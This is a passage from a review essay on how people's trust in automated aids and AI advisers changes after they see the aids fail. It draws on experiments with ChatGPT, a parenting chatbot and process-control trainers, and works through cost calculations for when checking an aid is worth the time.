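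How much trust people lose after a failure depends partly on how foolish the error looks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI's mistakes as they would a person's. Someone who fails an easy sum is probably bad at mathematics, so people conclude the same of an AI. In their first experiment, 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a mathematics problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and predicted again. A failure lowered their expectations more when the failed problem was easy for humans. But difficulty for humans was a poor guide to the AI's performance, because it did not correlate with the AI's success on the 414 problems in the set.

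Dreyfuss and Raux then tested the idea with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were useless, but some were closer to the subject than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to fit the seat seems a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Parents who saw the less reasonable errors lost 75 per cent more trust than those who saw the more reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39 per cent of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of the other group. Only 1.3 and 3.3 per cent respectively went on to use Dewey (roughly six people and 15), so there is little evidence on actual use.

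Other evidence is mixed. Anthis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it erred on tasks described as easy. In their own diagram experiment, however, the difficulty of the failed tasks did not significantly affect bids.

A trainer can avoid most of this distrust by staging plausible failures. If the aid reports a leaking valve when the valve is blocked, trainees practice catching a mistake they might accept in real work. An absurd diagnosis is easy to reject without checking, and it may make the aid seem worse than it is.

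Seeing errors does not always put people off, however. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI did better on the hard problems and worse on the easy ones. Even so, 34 per cent of people ended up choosing it for both kinds when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15 per cent when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

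### Trust, checking and rejection

A fall in trust matters mainly because of how it affects what people do next. They may check the aid more, which is the purpose of exposing them to failures, or they may reject its advice. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. In the Berlin experiment with an early failure, students trusted the aid less and checked it more, but they did not take significantly longer over each diagnosis.

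AutoCAMS makes this outcome likely because its readings show clearly whether a diagnosis is right. A suspicious student can open all the readings, see that they fit the diagnosis, and accept it. People who distrusted the model in *Algorithm Aversion* couldn't check its answers this way, so their distrust could only lead them to reject it. The same staged failures may therefore be fairly safe for a plant operator with good gauges but riskier for someone whose AI adviser gives answers that are hard to check.

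Checking also gives people a chance to regain their trust, because operators see that the aid was right each time they confirm a correct diagnosis. Someone who stops using the aid gets no such evidence. For example, a parent who refuses the link to Dewey will never find out that most of its answers are useful. Over-checking should therefore tend to fade, but outright rejection could last indefinitely.

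The process-control evidence suggests that lost trust can recover. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* describes experiments by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which faults reduced trust and later fault-free performance restored it. Trust also partly recovered after the early failure in Berlin, and among the groups tested a week after practice, differences in trust disappeared during the test. Ending practice with a run of correct diagnoses might similarly limit the loss of trust, though it might also weaken the lesson.

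### What the failure-exposure experiments left out

The published results from the Berlin experiments do not show how often exposure to failures made people reject a correct diagnosis. The fullest account of the early-failure experiment reports trust ratings, checking, verification times and commission errors, but not how many correct diagnoses people rejected. Bahner and colleagues describe the effects of practice with misses on complacency, omission errors and commission errors. The abstracts of the first false-diagnosis experiment and of the experiment with a week's delay do not mention rejected correct diagnoses either.

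The average verification time gives some indirect reassurance. A student who rejected a correct diagnosis would normally have spent time looking for another cause, so frequent rejections should have raised the average. But with only 22 students in each group, a few needless rejections could easily have gone unnoticed.

Researchers could probably answer the question directly from the log files. In each long schedule, 22 students each received 20 correct diagnoses, which gave 440 chances to reject good advice. If students who had experienced an early failure rejected no correct diagnoses, the upper bound on their rejection rate would be about 0.7 per cent, or somewhat higher after allowing for repeated decisions by the same people.

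Neither the account of the early-failure experiment nor the paper on misses gives side-task scores, which is another gap. An aid should leave people more attention for the rest of their work, and in the first of the 2012 experiments, students with the most automated version of AFIRA immediately became better at remembering the carbon dioxide entries. Side-task scores would show whether an early failure made people check so much that they lost this gain.

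Research on AI advisers comes closer to answering this question but still doesn't separate rejections of good advice from rejections of bad advice. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed the final advice less often after earlier errors, but the drop includes both kinds of rejection. Experiments on failure exposure have largely not tested over-distrust.

### When a check is worth the time

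Whether extra checking is excessive depends on what it costs and what it prevents. Suppose that a check takes 20 seconds and always catches an error, and that an uncaught error costs an hour. Checking pays when:

Failure rate × 3,600 seconds > 20 seconds

Failure rate > 20 ÷ 3,600 = 1 in 180

Over 1,800 uses, an operator who checks every time spends ten hours on checks. The benefit depends on how often the aid is wrong.

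| How often the aid is wrong | Time lost to errors without checks | Net result of checking every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 360 hours | Saves 350 hours |
| 1 in 50 | 36 hours | Saves 26 hours |
| 1 in 180 | 10 hours | Breaks even |
| 1 in 500 | 3.6 hours | Wastes 6.4 hours |
| 1 in 1,800 | 1 hour | Wastes 9 hours |

A trainee who sees the aid fail on one practice fault in five is right to check everything during practice. If the real aid fails once in 500 uses, the same habit wastes about 13 seconds per use on average. This loss is limited because an unnecessary check wastes at most the 20 seconds it takes. Failing to check an aid that is wrong once in 50 uses does far more harm. Trainers who are unsure how reliable an aid will be are therefore safer encouraging slightly too much checking than too little, provided that checks are quick.

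Slow checks are harder to justify. If a check takes ten minutes, as it might when a specialist has to repeat the aid's work, the break-even point rises to one error in six uses. Almost any useful aid is more reliable than that, so a habit of full checking would usually take more time than it saved unless each error wasted much more than an hour. If an error could waste 1,000 hours, a ten-minute check would be worthwhile when the aid was wrong more than once in 6,000 uses.

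Few checks catch every error. Some of the students, for example, looked at the readings without taking them in. If a 20-second check catches only half of the errors, errors have to be twice as common for the check to be worthwhile, so the break-even point becomes one in 90.

By this standard, the extra checking in the Berlin early-failure experiment would hardly count as over-distrust, even if AFIRA almost never failed. At five seconds a reading, it added less than a second per diagnosis.

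### Explaining why the aid failed

Explaining why an aid makes mistakes might limit the loss of trust. In Dzindolet and colleagues' study with the camouflaged soldiers, students who knew why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more. Air traffic controllers accept and rely on an automatic alert for aircraft that are about to come too close together, despite its known reliability problems. The EUROCONTROL review attributes this to the controllers understanding the alert's limits and seeing its benefits.

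A good explanation can also show people when to check. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 500 uses, and only when a sensor has frozen. A sensor is frozen in one use in 20, and the operator can see this on the display.

Failure rate when a sensor has frozen = (1 ÷ 500) ÷ (1 ÷ 20) = 1 in 25

Over 1,800 uses, an operator who never checks loses 3.6 hours to errors, while one who always checks spends ten hours checking. An operator who checks only when a sensor has frozen catches every error with 90 checks, which take half an hour.

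An explanation helps only if it is accurate and people can recognise the conditions it describes. An operator who has learned to worry only about frozen sensors will miss errors with other causes. An explanation can also give trainees a reason to stop checking, for example if the trainer blames the failure on a software fault that the manufacturer has since fixed. That could undo the benefit of staging the failure. According to the review, related experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues produced both too much and too little reliance, depending on the conditions.

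None of these experiments included an explanation of a failure staged during practice and then measured both later checking and the rejection of correct advice. The evidence that explanations restore trust is encouraging, but it does not show that they restore the right amount.

### Telling trainees the real failure rate

Trainers could also correct the false picture by telling people, after practice, how often the aid fails in service. It would help to explain the stakes too, because an operator who hears only that an aid is wrong once in 500 uses may conclude that checking is pointless. When an error is dangerous, checking might still be worthwhile by the break-even calculation.

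The statement may not change behaviour much. In the Berlin experiments, warning people that the aid could fail had less effect than letting them experience a failure, and a reassuring number may likewise have less effect than the memory of one. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* were told that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, but they still lost confidence in it after seeing its forecasts. The comparison is rough because that description gave no error rate.

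The stated rate may also be wrong for the place where people use the aid. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, by He, Bharos and Gadiraju, points out that machine-learning models can perform differently on unfamiliar data, which makes performance figures from a particular dataset unreliable. A hospital would do better to give its staff the error rate from its own patients than the one in the manufacturer's brochure.

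An experiment could test the remedy by giving all participants the same failures in practice and then telling only half the participants the real failure rate. If the remedy works, that half should accept more correct diagnoses than the other half, or spend less time on them, without following more wrong ones.
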